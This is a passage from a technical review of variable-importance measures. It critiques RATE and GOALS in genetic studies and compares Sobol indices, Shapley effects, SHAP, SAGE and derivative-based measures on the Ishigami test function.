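A slope alone does not show whether an effect is distinguishable from zero. Crawford and colleagues turn the posterior of $\tilde\beta$ into a score called RATE (relative centrality). For each input $j$, they compare two distributions of all the other effects, $\tilde\beta_{-j}$. One is their ordinary posterior, and the other is their posterior if $\tilde\beta_j$ is exactly zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference, and RATE is each input's share of the total:

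$$\mathrm{KLD}_j = D_{KL}\big(p(\tilde\beta_{-j})\,\big\|\,p(\tilde\beta_{-j}\mid\tilde\beta_j = 0)\big), \qquad \mathrm{RATE}_j = \frac{\mathrm{KLD}_j}{\sum_l \mathrm{KLD}_l}.$$

Suppose two effects have posterior means of 2 and 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Fixing the first effect at zero moves the mean of the second from 0 to −1 and reduces its variance from 1 to 0.75, which gives a divergence of 0.69. Fixing the second at zero, which is already its mean, leaves the mean of the first at 2 and only reduces its variance, which gives a divergence of 0.02. The RATE scores are therefore about 0.97 and 0.03.

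If the correlation is zero, learning one effect gives no information about the other. Both divergences are then zero, so RATE is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The same would happen if the first effect had a mean of 200 instead of 2.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz et al., 2019) extends the method to neural networks. It uses the same structure as Deng and colleagues, with fixed hidden layers and a normal distribution for the last layer's weights, $w$. If $H$ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer, then $\tilde\beta = X^\dagger Hw$ is also normal, and the RATE calculation is unchanged.

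### What centrality rewards

Crawford and colleagues borrow the word "centrality" from the study of networks, where it describes how important a node is to the rest of the network. Their stated aim is to find variants that matter through their relationships with other variants as well as on their own. The formula for a normal posterior shows what this means in practice. It simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KLD}_j = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log(1-R_j^2) + \frac{R_j^2}{1-R_j^2}\,(1+z_j^2)\right],$$

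where $z_j$ is the posterior mean of $\tilde\beta_j$ divided by its standard deviation, and $R_j^2$ is the share of its posterior variance that the other effects explain. The score increases with the strength of the evidence that the effect is not zero, $z_j$, and with the effect's dependence on the others, $R_j^2$.

This dependence can outweigh the evidence. The table below shows two independent pairs of effects, A and B.

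| Effect | Mean in standard deviations | Correlation within the pair | Divergence | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0.95 | 21.3 | 57% |
| A2 | 0 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 9% |
| B1 | 5 | 0.71 | 12.7 | 34% |
| B2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

B1 is five standard deviations from zero, but A1, which is only two away, scores higher.

In linear regression with a flat prior, $R_j^2$ is also the share of variance in input $j$ that the other inputs explain. When inputs are correlated, their effects depend on each other because the data cannot show which input is responsible. RATE therefore gives higher scores to inputs that other inputs can predict. This has little to do with whether the inputs interact in the fitted function. In genetics, RATE gives higher scores to variants that are usually inherited with their neighbours on the chromosome.

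RATE can still rank independent inputs well in practice. Crawford and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals with 25 independent variants, three of which affected the trait, and RATE scored those three highest. In a sample of this size, random variation makes each $R_j^2$ around 0.01. Since these values are similar, the ranking mostly follows $z_j^2$. Dividing by the total then hides how small the correlations behind the scores are.

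### The 1/p threshold

Crawford and colleagues treat an input as significant if its RATE exceeds $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. RATE scores add up to 1, so $1/p$ is their average. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one must exceed this average, even when the response is pure noise.

The null hypothesis behind the threshold is that all inputs are equally important, not that none matters, so a low score does not show that an input is irrelevant. Crawford and colleagues illustrate this null hypothesis by giving all 25 simulated variants an effect of 1. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues object that $1/p$ approaches zero as inputs are added, so every input will eventually count as important. But the scores shrink too, and they can't all exceed $1/p$ because it is their average.

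RATE's $1/p$ threshold makes it look powerful beside stricter methods. In a simulation with 5,747 real variants and a trait partly determined by ancestry, RATE found 72% of the causal variants when half of the genetic signal came from interactions, while the single-variant linear scan found 32%. These percentages are not directly comparable because the scan used a Bonferroni threshold, $p < 8.7 \times 10^{-6}$, which aims to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. The $1/p$ threshold has no such guarantee.

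Real plant data show a similar problem. Crawford and colleagues analysed six chemical traits in 403 plants of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small relative of cabbage, using 524 genetic markers. RATE selected between 64 and 165 markers for each trait. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the selected markers and compared the share of variance it explained with the share explained by markers from the single-variant scan.

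For the trait I3M, the scan selected 75 markers, which explained 35.3% of the variance. RATE selected the same 75 and 55 more, which together explained 47.2%. This is very little evidence that the extra markers matter, because extra inputs always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, and adding 55 irrelevant markers would be expected to raise the figure to about 46%. RATE did better on the trait MT8, where 14 extra markers raised the variance explained from 52.7% to 61.0%, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Part of that gain may still come from selecting and testing the markers on the same plants.

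### What a straight line leaves out

A more basic limitation of the effect size analogue is that a linear projection can miss an input's effect entirely. If the inputs are independent and standardised, then in a large sample $\tilde\beta_1 = E[x_1 f]$. For $f = x_1^2$ and an input symmetric about zero, this is $E[x_1^3] = 0$. For $f = x_1x_2$, it is $E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2] = 0$. In both cases $x_1$ affects the predictions, but its effect size gives RATE no signal.

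Genetic data often hide this problem because counts of 0, 1 and 2 are not centred on zero. Suppose two independent variants each have an average of 0.6 copies. If $f = x_1x_2$, an extra copy of the first raises the prediction by $x_2$, which averages 0.6, so $\tilde\beta_1 = 0.6$. Under the usual assumption that a person inherits the two copies independently, linear effects account for 63% of the variance of this product. If researchers subtract the means before multiplying, the product has no linear effects. A linear projection can therefore easily detect the variants in an "interaction-only" simulation or miss them entirely, depending on how the researchers code the inputs.

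The projection can include more than linear terms. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues describe removing the linear part of $f$, regressing the remainder on the squared inputs to get a second set of coefficients $\gamma$, and scoring each variable by $\tilde\beta_j^2 + \gamma_j^2$. Squaring the coefficients keeps positive and negative effects from canceling. This score detects $x_1^2$ but still misses the interaction $x_1x_2$.

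Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2021), in *Model Interpretation Through Lower-Dimensional Posterior Summarization*, develop this idea more generally. They fit a flexible model and then approximate its fitted function with a simpler one. Projecting each posterior draw of $f$ gives the uncertainty in the summary. They applied the method to a Gaussian process model of house prices in California census tracts, using three summaries:

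| Summary of the fitted function | $f = x_1^2$ | $f = x_1x_2$ (centred inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Missed | Missed |
| Additive: one curve per input | Recovered | Missed |
| Additive with pairwise interactions | Recovered | Recovered |

An analyst can also check whether a summary is too simple by measuring how much of the variance of $f$ it explains. The main difficulty is the number of interactions. The 5,747 variants form 16.5 million possible pairs, so an analyst would first have to narrow down the list. Kowal (2021) similarly looks for simple formulas, such as linear models with few inputs, that best reproduce a Bayesian model's predictions of a chosen quantity.

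### GOALS: shifting one input

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues avoid projection altogether. Their score, GOALS (global and local score), adds a constant $\xi$ to one input and records how the prediction changes:

$$\delta_i^{(j)} = f(x_i) - f(x_i + \xi e_j), \qquad \bar\delta^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i^{(j)}.$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 for input $j$ and 0 for every other input. The local score $\delta_i^{(j)}$ describes one individual, and its average $\bar\delta^{(j)}$ is the global score. The original prediction comes first in the subtraction, so an input that raises the prediction has a negative score. In a linear model, everyone's local score is $-\xi\beta_j$. (A formula in the paper's supplement makes the score depend on the individual's genotype even in a linear model, because of a transposed matrix.)

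The method works with any model that returns predictions, and a Gaussian process makes it especially fast. Let $A = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, and let $B^{(j)}$ contain the kernel values between the original individuals and the shifted ones. The posterior means of the local scores are

$$\hat\delta^{(j)} = \big(K - B^{(j)\top}\big)A^{-1}y.$$

This is the usual prediction formula at the original points minus the same formula at the shifted points. For the kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\theta\|x-x'\|^2)$, the new matrix is a rescaled version of the old one:

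$$B^{(j)}_{ii'} = K_{ii'}\exp\big(-\theta[\xi^2 - 2\xi(x_{ij} - x_{i'j})]\big).$$

The analyst computes $A^{-1}y$ once, and each input then takes about $n^2$ operations, as in the VAR method.

The local scores also have a joint normal posterior, with covariance

$$2K - B^{(j)} - B^{(j)\top} - \big(K - B^{(j)\top}\big)A^{-1}\big(K - B^{(j)}\big).$$

(The published version of this formula lacks the opening "$2K -$".) Winn-Nuñez and colleagues rank inputs by the posterior means alone and do not propose a significance threshold, though they suggest that one could be based on these variances or on refitting the model to shuffled responses. The KL method for Gaussian processes also shifts an input, but by a tiny amount, and it includes the uncertainty in the score.

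Shifting an input can require the model to extrapolate. For example, adding one copy of a variant gives three copies to someone who already has two, which is biologically impossible. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues acknowledge this in an earlier version of the paper but believe it did not affect their overall results.

### When the shifts cancel

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues argue that GOALS captures nonlinear effects because it measures a shift in function space. Its local scores do capture these effects, but averaging the scores can cancel them. For $f = x_1x_2$, shifting $x_1$ by $\xi$ gives each individual a local score of $-\xi x_2$. If $x_2$ is centred, these scores average to zero, as do the function's slopes with respect to $x_1$.

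The table compares three scores of $x_1$ for independent standard normal inputs and a shift of $\xi = 1$.

| Function | Effect size analogue | GOALS global score | Mean squared local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $x_1^2$ | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| $x_1^2 - x_1$ | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GOALS does detect the symmetric curve $x_1^2$, because adding $\xi$ to everyone's $x_1$ raises the average prediction. But the curve's score relative to a linear input's depends on the size of the shift. The average change is $\xi^2$ for the curve and $\xi$ for a linear input with a slope of 1. With a shift of 0.05, the curve scores a twentieth as much as the linear input, and with a shift of 2 it scores twice as much. In the third row, the average change is zero at $\xi = 1$, so GOALS misses an input that the linear projection detects.

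For the centred product, GOALS fails at every size of shift, just as the linear projection does. Squaring the local scores before averaging them would solve the problem in every row. For small shifts, the resulting mean divided by $\xi^2$ is approximately the mean squared derivative.

### The test with 25 inputs

The reported results seem to contradict this argument. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations of 25 inputs, with the signal making up 60% of the variance in the response. In one scenario, six inputs affected the response only through interactions. Inputs 8 and 9 each interacted with input 10, and inputs 23 and 24 each with input 25. Over 100 simulated data sets, GOALS separated the causal inputs from the others better than RATE did. The researchers attribute the difference to RATE's linear projection.

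The published paper describes the inputs as independent standard normal draws. The signed shifts should then average close to zero for all six causal inputs, because the other input in each product has a mean of zero.

One possible explanation is that the researchers took absolute values. The simulated effects could be positive or negative, yet the plotted scores start at zero, which suggests that they show magnitudes. But it matters whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. For $f = x_1x_2$, the average of the absolute shifts is 0.8, while the absolute value of the average shift is still close to zero. The paper's formula averages signed scores, and the text does not mention absolute values.

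Alternatively, the inputs may not have been centred. The earlier version describes the same experiment with simulated genotypes coded 0, 1 and 2, for which a product has linear effects. This would explain why GOALS found the interacting inputs, but it would undermine the explanation for RATE's poorer results, because the effect size analogue and the average shift have the same size for such a product. RATE might instead do worse because its divergence grows with the square of an effect and its scores sum to 1 across inputs, so a few strong effects can push weaker ones below the threshold.

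Zero does not work as a cutoff for GOALS scores, whether they are magnitudes or signed values. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues count a causal input as found if its score is above zero, and say that every input should fall below the threshold when the response is pure noise. Magnitudes can't fall below zero. If the scores are signed, a causal input that raises the prediction has a negative score and would count as missed.

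In another scenario, which tested the local scores, input 22 affected the response in only half of the population, and its local scores formed two distinct groups. But a function of the inputs can distinguish the two halves only if the inputs differ between them, and Winn-Nuñez and colleagues do not describe any such difference. Without one, the best prediction uses half the effect for everyone.

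### The test with 5,747 variants

A larger simulation used the real genotypes of 2,938 people at 5,747 variants on chromosome 22. In each of 100 data sets, the researchers chose 30 variants at random to be causal and simulated a trait with 30% genetic signal. The signal came either from additive effects alone or equally from additive effects and pairwise interactions. In half of the scenarios, broad ancestry differences between people explained up to another 10% of the trait. The earlier version of the paper gives the AUROC for five methods:

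| Method | Additive | Additive, with ancestry | Interactions | Interactions, with ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOALS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| RATE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Single-variant linear scan | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Elastic net | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lasso | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The lasso and elastic net are linear regressions that shrink coefficients towards zero. The published version also compares GOALS with random forests, gradient boosting and BART, and GOALS did better than all three in every scenario.

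The simplest method, the single-variant scan, had the highest score in three of the four scenarios, including the two with interactions. But every causal variant also had an additive effect, so a method could succeed without detecting any interactions. The simulation therefore cannot show whether GOALS finds variants that act only through interactions.

The ranking must have used the magnitudes of the scores. About half of the simulated effects were negative, so ranking variants by signed scores would have put half of the causal ones at the bottom of the list and given an AUROC close to 0.5. The results do not show whether the researchers took absolute values before or after averaging.

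Winn-Nuñez and colleagues also varied the shift $\xi$ from 0.05 to 2 and found almost no difference in the results. This is expected with so many inputs. Two people typically differ by a squared distance of about 11,500 across 5,747 standardised variants, and the kernel's length-scale comes from the median distance, so moving one variant by two units barely changes any kernel value. The fitted function is therefore almost straight over that range, which makes each local score nearly proportional to $\xi$ and the global score close to an average slope. The choice of $\xi$ could still matter for a model with few inputs and a strongly curved fitted function.

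GOALS is much faster than RATE. With 500 inputs and 1,000 observations, RATE took an average of 60 seconds on a computing cluster with 30 nodes, while GOALS took one second. RATE's running time grows at least with the cube of the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs would take about 17 hours or more on the same cluster.

### The mouse study

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues then applied GOALS to data on 10,227 genetic variants in 1,814 mice. The mice came from 85 families, all descended from eight inbred strains. They studied body weight, the percentage of CD8+ cells (a type of immune cell) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which carries cholesterol in the blood. Crawford and colleagues had already analysed these traits with RATE and estimated that interactions explained most of the genetic variation, especially for HDL.

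GOALS and RATE shared nine of their ten top-ranked variants for the immune cells. They shared only three for body weight, although both found a strong signal on the X chromosome. The difference was most striking for HDL, where the top ten variants from RATE, random forests, gradient boosting and BART lay mainly within two genes, on chromosomes 1 and X. The top ten from GOALS were spread over five other chromosomes, near 13 genes that Winn-Nuñez and colleagues consider relevant.

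They suggest that GOALS found these additional variants because it works in function space and so detects non-additive effects better. But RATE also starts from the fitted function, and the global GOALS score is close to an average slope when there are this many inputs. RATE tends to give higher scores to variants that other variants can predict, which might explain why its top ten were clustered together. But that would not explain the tree-based results. The agreement between four methods suggests that the signals on chromosomes 1 and X are real.

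The main evidence for the GOALS ranking is that earlier studies had linked several of the genes to cholesterol, fat or metabolism. This makes the findings plausible, but it is weak evidence that GOALS is more accurate. Several of the named "genes", such as *Hyplip2*, are chromosome regions (loci) that earlier breeding experiments linked to a trait. These regions can be large, and researchers have catalogued many for cholesterol and weight, so even a randomly chosen variant may lie near one. Counting distinct genes also favours rankings whose variants are scattered across the genome, because ten variants on five chromosomes will usually be near more genes than ten neighbouring variants.

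Crawford and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to support RATE. RATE's HDL signal on chromosome 1 includes *Ath-1*, a gene already known to affect HDL levels in mice. Published links support both rankings, so they cannot show which is better. Some of this evidence is also not independent, because both papers cite the original study of these same mice. A stronger test would count how many known genes lie near ten randomly chosen variants, or check whether the new variants predict HDL in other mice.

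To compare local scores with SHAP, which uses Shapley values, Winn-Nuñez and colleagues had to limit SHAP to one chromosome for each trait, whereas GOALS ran on the whole genome. SHAP took about 8 hours for 372 variants, 8 for 375 and 23 for 758. The software must have used an approximation, because 372 variants have about $10^{112}$ subsets, although the paper describes SHAP as considering every subset of the variants on the chromosome.

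The researchers compared local scores between cages because mice that share a cage also share food, water and infections. For each top variant, they plotted the four cages with the highest average scores and the four with the lowest. The averages differed widely, especially for HDL, and the researchers concluded that GOALS captures environmental variation. But choosing the most extreme cages guarantees some difference. More importantly, the model's only inputs were genetic variants, so two mice with the same genotype would receive the same local score in any cage. The differences between cages must therefore come from genetic differences between the mice. The environment could influence the scores only indirectly, for example if relatives shared cages and the model attributed the cage's effects to their shared genes.

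## A known test function: five measures, different rankings

In the mouse study, nobody knew the true effects of the genetic variants, so two rankings could differ because of the measures, the fitted models or chance. A function with a known formula leaves only the measures. A common choice is the Ishigami function,

$$f(x) = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1,$$

with three independent inputs, each uniform between −π and π. Ishigami and Homma introduced it in 1990 for sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's inputs affect its output. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calls it the most used analytical test function in that field.

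Treating this formula as the fitted function removes estimation error, and because the inputs are independent, no measure has to extrapolate. Even so, different function-space measures rank $x_1$ first, second or last in importance among the three inputs.

### Splitting the variance

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), also known as the Sobol decomposition, writes $f$ as a constant plus a function of each input and of each combination of inputs:

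$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average prediction. The function $f_j$ is the average prediction at each value of $x_j$, minus $f_0$. The interaction $f_{jk}$ is the average prediction at each pair of values, minus $f_0$, $f_j$ and $f_k$.

In the Ishigami function, $\sin x_1$ averages 0, $\sin^2 x_2$ averages 1/2 and $x_3^4$ averages π⁴/5, or about 19.5. The terms are therefore

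$$f_0 = 3.5, \quad f_1 = 2.95\sin x_1, \quad f_2 = 7\sin^2 x_2 - 3.5, \quad f_3 = 0, \quad f_{13} = 0.1\big(x_3^4 - \tfrac{\pi^4}{5}\big)\sin x_1,$$

and all the others are zero. Averaging over $x_3$ nearly triples the coefficient of $\sin x_1$. Averaging over $x_1$ makes $x_3$ disappear, because $\sin x_1$ is positive as often as it is negative.

When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

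| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 4.35 | 31% |
| $x_2$ alone | 6.13 | 44% |
| $x_3$ alone | 0 | 0% |
| Interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 3.37 | 24% |
| Whole function | 13.84 | 100% |

As with the product of two genetic variants, these shares depend on the input distribution as well as the function. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive the shares for a product of independent, identically distributed inputs. For $x_1x_2$, the inputs' separate effects account for $2/(2+c^2)$ of the variance, where $c$ is the standard deviation of each input divided by its mean. This share is 97% when $c$ is 1/4 and 11% when $c$ is 4.

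### Main and total indices

Dividing an input's main and total effects by the variance of $f$ gives its main and total indices. With $x_{-j}$ for all inputs except $x_j$,

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f \mid x_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

For the Ishigami function, the main indices are 0.31, 0.44 and 0, and the total indices are 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) lists the same values.

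The main index measures how much the variance of $f$ would fall, on average, if we learned only the value of $x_j$. The total index measures how much variance would remain if we learned everything except $x_j$. Learning $x_3$ alone does not reduce the variance on average, so its main index is zero. The variance of the predictions still depends on $x_3$, and is 6.6 when $x_3 = 0$ and 63.8 when $x_3 = \pi$. The main index does not reflect this because it depends only on the average prediction at each value of $x_3$.

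A good estimate of the main index will therefore also be close to zero for $x_3$. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) estimated main indices with three kinds of fitted model, using the Ishigami function as one of its two main tests. All three ranked the inputs correctly and gave scores near zero wherever the exact index was zero. Random forests sometimes moderately overestimated the scores of the most influential inputs.

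Permutation importance is not a separate measure in this example. If we hold the other inputs fixed, the predictions before and after shuffling $x_j$ are two independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, gives the resulting identity,

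$$E\big[(f(x) - f(x_j', x_{-j}))^2\big] = 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})\big].$$

The left side also equals the rise in squared error if $f$ is the true average response. The permutation scores are therefore 15.4, 12.3 and 6.7, exactly twice the total effects. They add to about 2.5 times the variance of $f$, so they are not shares of that variance.

### Dividing the interaction: Shapley effects

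The main indices add up to 0.76 because they leave out the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, while the total indices add up to 1.24 because they count it twice. An analyst who wants shares that add up to 1 needs a rule for dividing the interaction between the two inputs.

The Shapley value is such a rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be what a set of players $S$ can earn together, with $d$ players in all. Player $j$ receives

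$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is what $j$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $j$.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists four axioms that no other rule satisfies together. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the full group's earnings. Symmetry requires equal payments to players who always add the same amount as each other. The null player property requires that a player who never adds anything receives nothing. Linearity requires a player's payment in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's payments in each.

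In a Shapley effect, the players are inputs and $v(S)$ is the variance of $f$ that the inputs in $S$ explain, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_S])$. The input $x_1$ adds 4.35 if it comes before $x_3$ and 7.72 if it comes after, so its Shapley effect is the average, 6.03. For $x_3$, the two amounts are 0 and 3.37, with an average of 1.69. The effect of $x_2$ is 6.13 in every order. With independent inputs, the general result is

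$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \ni j} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{|u|},$$

so each interaction is split equally among its inputs. As shares of the variance, the Shapley effects are 0.436, 0.442 and 0.122.

Calculating the effects directly requires every subset of inputs, but Goda found a simple way to estimate them all by random sampling. The algorithm draws two independent observations, $x$ and $y$, and changes $x$ into $y$ one input at a time, in random order. After each change, it computes half the squared difference between the new prediction and the original $f(x)$, and assigns the increase since the previous step to the input that just changed. Once every input has changed, the contributions sum to half the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, which on average equals the variance of $f$.

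With 16,384 pairs of observations, this takes about 65,500 predictions for the Ishigami function. An earlier algorithm that used almost the same number of predictions had wider confidence intervals and underestimated the effect of $x_2$. The exact effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by only 0.09, so a small error can reverse their ranking.

### SHAP and SAGE: other uses of the same rule

SHAP applies the Shapley value to a single prediction, where $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $S$ keep their observed values and the others vary. SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a property that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls local accuracy. Most SHAP software uses marginal sampling for the inputs that vary, which makes no difference when the inputs are independent.

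At $x = (\pi/2, \pi/2, 0)$, the Ishigami function equals 8, which is 4.5 above its average of 3.5. The SHAP values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.97, 3.50 and −0.97. The value for $x_3$ is negative because $x_3 = 0$ removes a term that would otherwise add 1.95 on average. SHAP divides this loss equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

SHAP values average to zero over the population, so analysts usually average their sizes to get a global score. For this function, the mean absolute values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.88, 2.23 and 0.66, and the mean squares are 5.19, 6.13 and 0.84. The mean squares add up to 12.2, not the function's variance of 13.8, because the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are correlated. Zhu and Apley point out that these global averages do not add up as the local values do.

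SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the rule to prediction error. The value $v(S)$ is how much knowing the inputs in $S$ reduces the expected loss, compared with always predicting the average. If the loss is squared error, the inputs are independent, and $f$ is the true average response, this reduction equals the explained variance. The SAGE values of the Ishigami inputs then equal their Shapley effects.

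The Shapley effect and the SAGE value differ when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of $f = x_1$ with an unrelated response, the Shapley effect of $x_1$ is 1, but its SAGE value is −1 because using $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 2.

### Why the rankings differ

The table lists the five measures. The linear coefficient, which is analogous to the effect size in the genetic studies, is the slope of the linear function that best approximates $f$.

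| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main index | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| Total index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| Shapley effect (share) | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| Mean squared derivative | 7.7 | 24.5 | 11.0 | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |
| Linear coefficient | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | $x_1$, then a tie |

The three variance measures differ only in how much of the interaction they assign to $x_1$. The main index assigns it none, the Shapley effect half and the total index all. The input $x_1$ needs 53% of the interaction to overtake $x_2$, so the equal split in the Shapley effect leaves $x_2$ narrowly ahead.

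Derivatives measure how steep the function is, so they give higher scores to inputs that make it rise and fall quickly. Between −π and π, $\sin x_1$ completes one cycle and $\sin^2 x_2$ completes two. Doubling the frequency of a wave quadruples its mean squared derivative without changing its variance. The mean squared derivative is therefore four times the total effect for $x_2$, but equal to it for $x_1$. The effect of $x_3$ is almost flat near zero and very steep near ±π, and 79% of its derivative score comes from the outermost fifth of its range. Standardising the inputs would not change this ranking, because all three have the same variance.

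Bastian and Rabitz found a similar difference for $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The main effects account for two thirds of the variance. But when they scored single inputs and the interaction by squared derivatives, the single inputs accounted for four fifths of the total. The slope in $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$, so it includes part of the interaction.

The linear coefficients show only whether $f$ tends to rise or fall along an input. The best linear approximation of the Ishigami function explains only 19% of its variance. It misses $x_2$ because $\sin^2 x_2$ is symmetric about zero, and it misses $x_3$ because the sign of its effect depends on $x_1$. Average slopes do even worse, since they are zero for all three inputs. The global GOALS score, which is the average signed change in $f$ after shifting an input, is also zero for all three, whatever the size of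 the shift.

These disagreements come from the shape of the function, and other functions produce fewer of them. Goda also tested the Sobol g-function, which has ten inputs here and multiplies together one term for each,

$$f(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{10} \frac{|4x_j - 2| + a_j}{1 + a_j}, \qquad a_j = j - 1,$$

with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Main, total and Shapley effects all rank the inputs from $x_1$ down to $x_{10}$. The mean squared derivative gives the same ranking, because every input enters through the same V-shaped curve, and it is exactly 48 times the total effect for each of them. The linear coefficients are all zero.

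### What a small derivative guarantees

Although derivatives and total indices can rank inputs differently, a small enough derivative guarantees a small total index. If we fix every input except $x_j$, then $f$ varies only with $x_j$. The Poincaré inequality limits the variance of such a function to a constant $C_j$ times its mean squared derivative. Averaging over the other inputs gives

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\,E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\Big].$$

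The constant depends only on the distribution of $x_j$. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) calculates it for several distributions common in engineering. For a normal input, it is the variance. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) gives 1/π² for a uniform input on the interval from 0 to 1, which becomes 4 when rescaled to the interval from −π to π.

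For the Ishigami function, the upper bounds on the total indices are 2.2, 7.1 and 3.2. They are correct but useless, because a total index can never exceed 1. With these inputs, the bound is exact for half a wave, $\sin(x/2)$, and becomes looser as the function oscillates faster.

Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, derive another bound that gives less weight to slopes near the ends of the range. On the interval from −π to π, it multiplies each squared derivative by $(\pi^2 - x_j^2)/2$ before averaging. The bounds become 1.7, 5.9 and 0.87. Only the bound for $x_3$ is informative, and it is still far above the true value of 0.24. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a general version that allows other weights.

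The bound is more useful for discarding inputs than for ranking them. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as unimportant if its bound is below, say, 5%. This can save a lot of computation when a model has many inputs, because automatic differentiation gives all the derivatives at a point using at most about six times as much computation as one prediction. An input with a large derivative may still be unimportant, as the small, rapid cosine wave in the section on neural networks showed. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, the two rankings are similar only for linear or nearly linear functions.

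A nonlinear change of scale can affect derivative scores even more than a change of units. Roustant and colleagues take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, where each mean squared derivative is 1 and each total index is 1/2. Replacing each input with its percentile makes both mean squared derivatives infinite, because the function becomes extremely steep near the lowest and highest percentiles. The total indices stay at 1/2 because the predictions and their probabilities are the same.

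### Should the scores add up to the variance?

Goda argues that main and total indices make it hard to judge whether one input matters more than another, because neither set adds up to 1. Shapley effects do add up to 1, and each lies between the input's main and total effects. An analyst can report that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each account for about 44% of the variance and $x_3$ for 12%, without omitting any variance or counting any of it twice.

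But the 12% does not show what kind of effect $x_3$ has. A main effect of 12% would give the same score as half of a 24% interaction. Learning $x_3$ alone would reduce the variance by 12% if $x_3$ had the main effect, but not at all if it had only the interaction. Zhu and Apley therefore prefer separate main and total scores, whose difference shows how strongly an input interacts with others. Someone deciding whether to stop measuring $x_3$ needs the total score, because 24% of the variance would remain unexplained without $x_3$.

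The shares also depend on how the analyst defines the inputs. For example, if $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, each input's Shapley effect is a third of the variance. If the data set contains the product $z = x_2x_3$ instead of $x_2$ and $x_3$, then $f = x_1z$ and the share of $x_1$ rises to a half, although its role in the function is the same. The total index of $x_1$ is 1 in both cases.

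Zhu and Apley's main objection concerns correlated inputs. If $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs have a strong negative correlation, $f$ hardly varies, so both scores must be close to zero. Yet a unit change in either input changes the prediction by 1, which would matter if someone could later control the inputs separately.

With independent inputs and few interactions, the choice of measure hardly matters. In Goda's example from structural engineering, a model uses six inputs, such as a steel plate's width and thickness, to predict when the plate will buckle. Each input's main and total effects are almost equal, so its Shapley effect can't differ much from either.

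### Objections to SHAP

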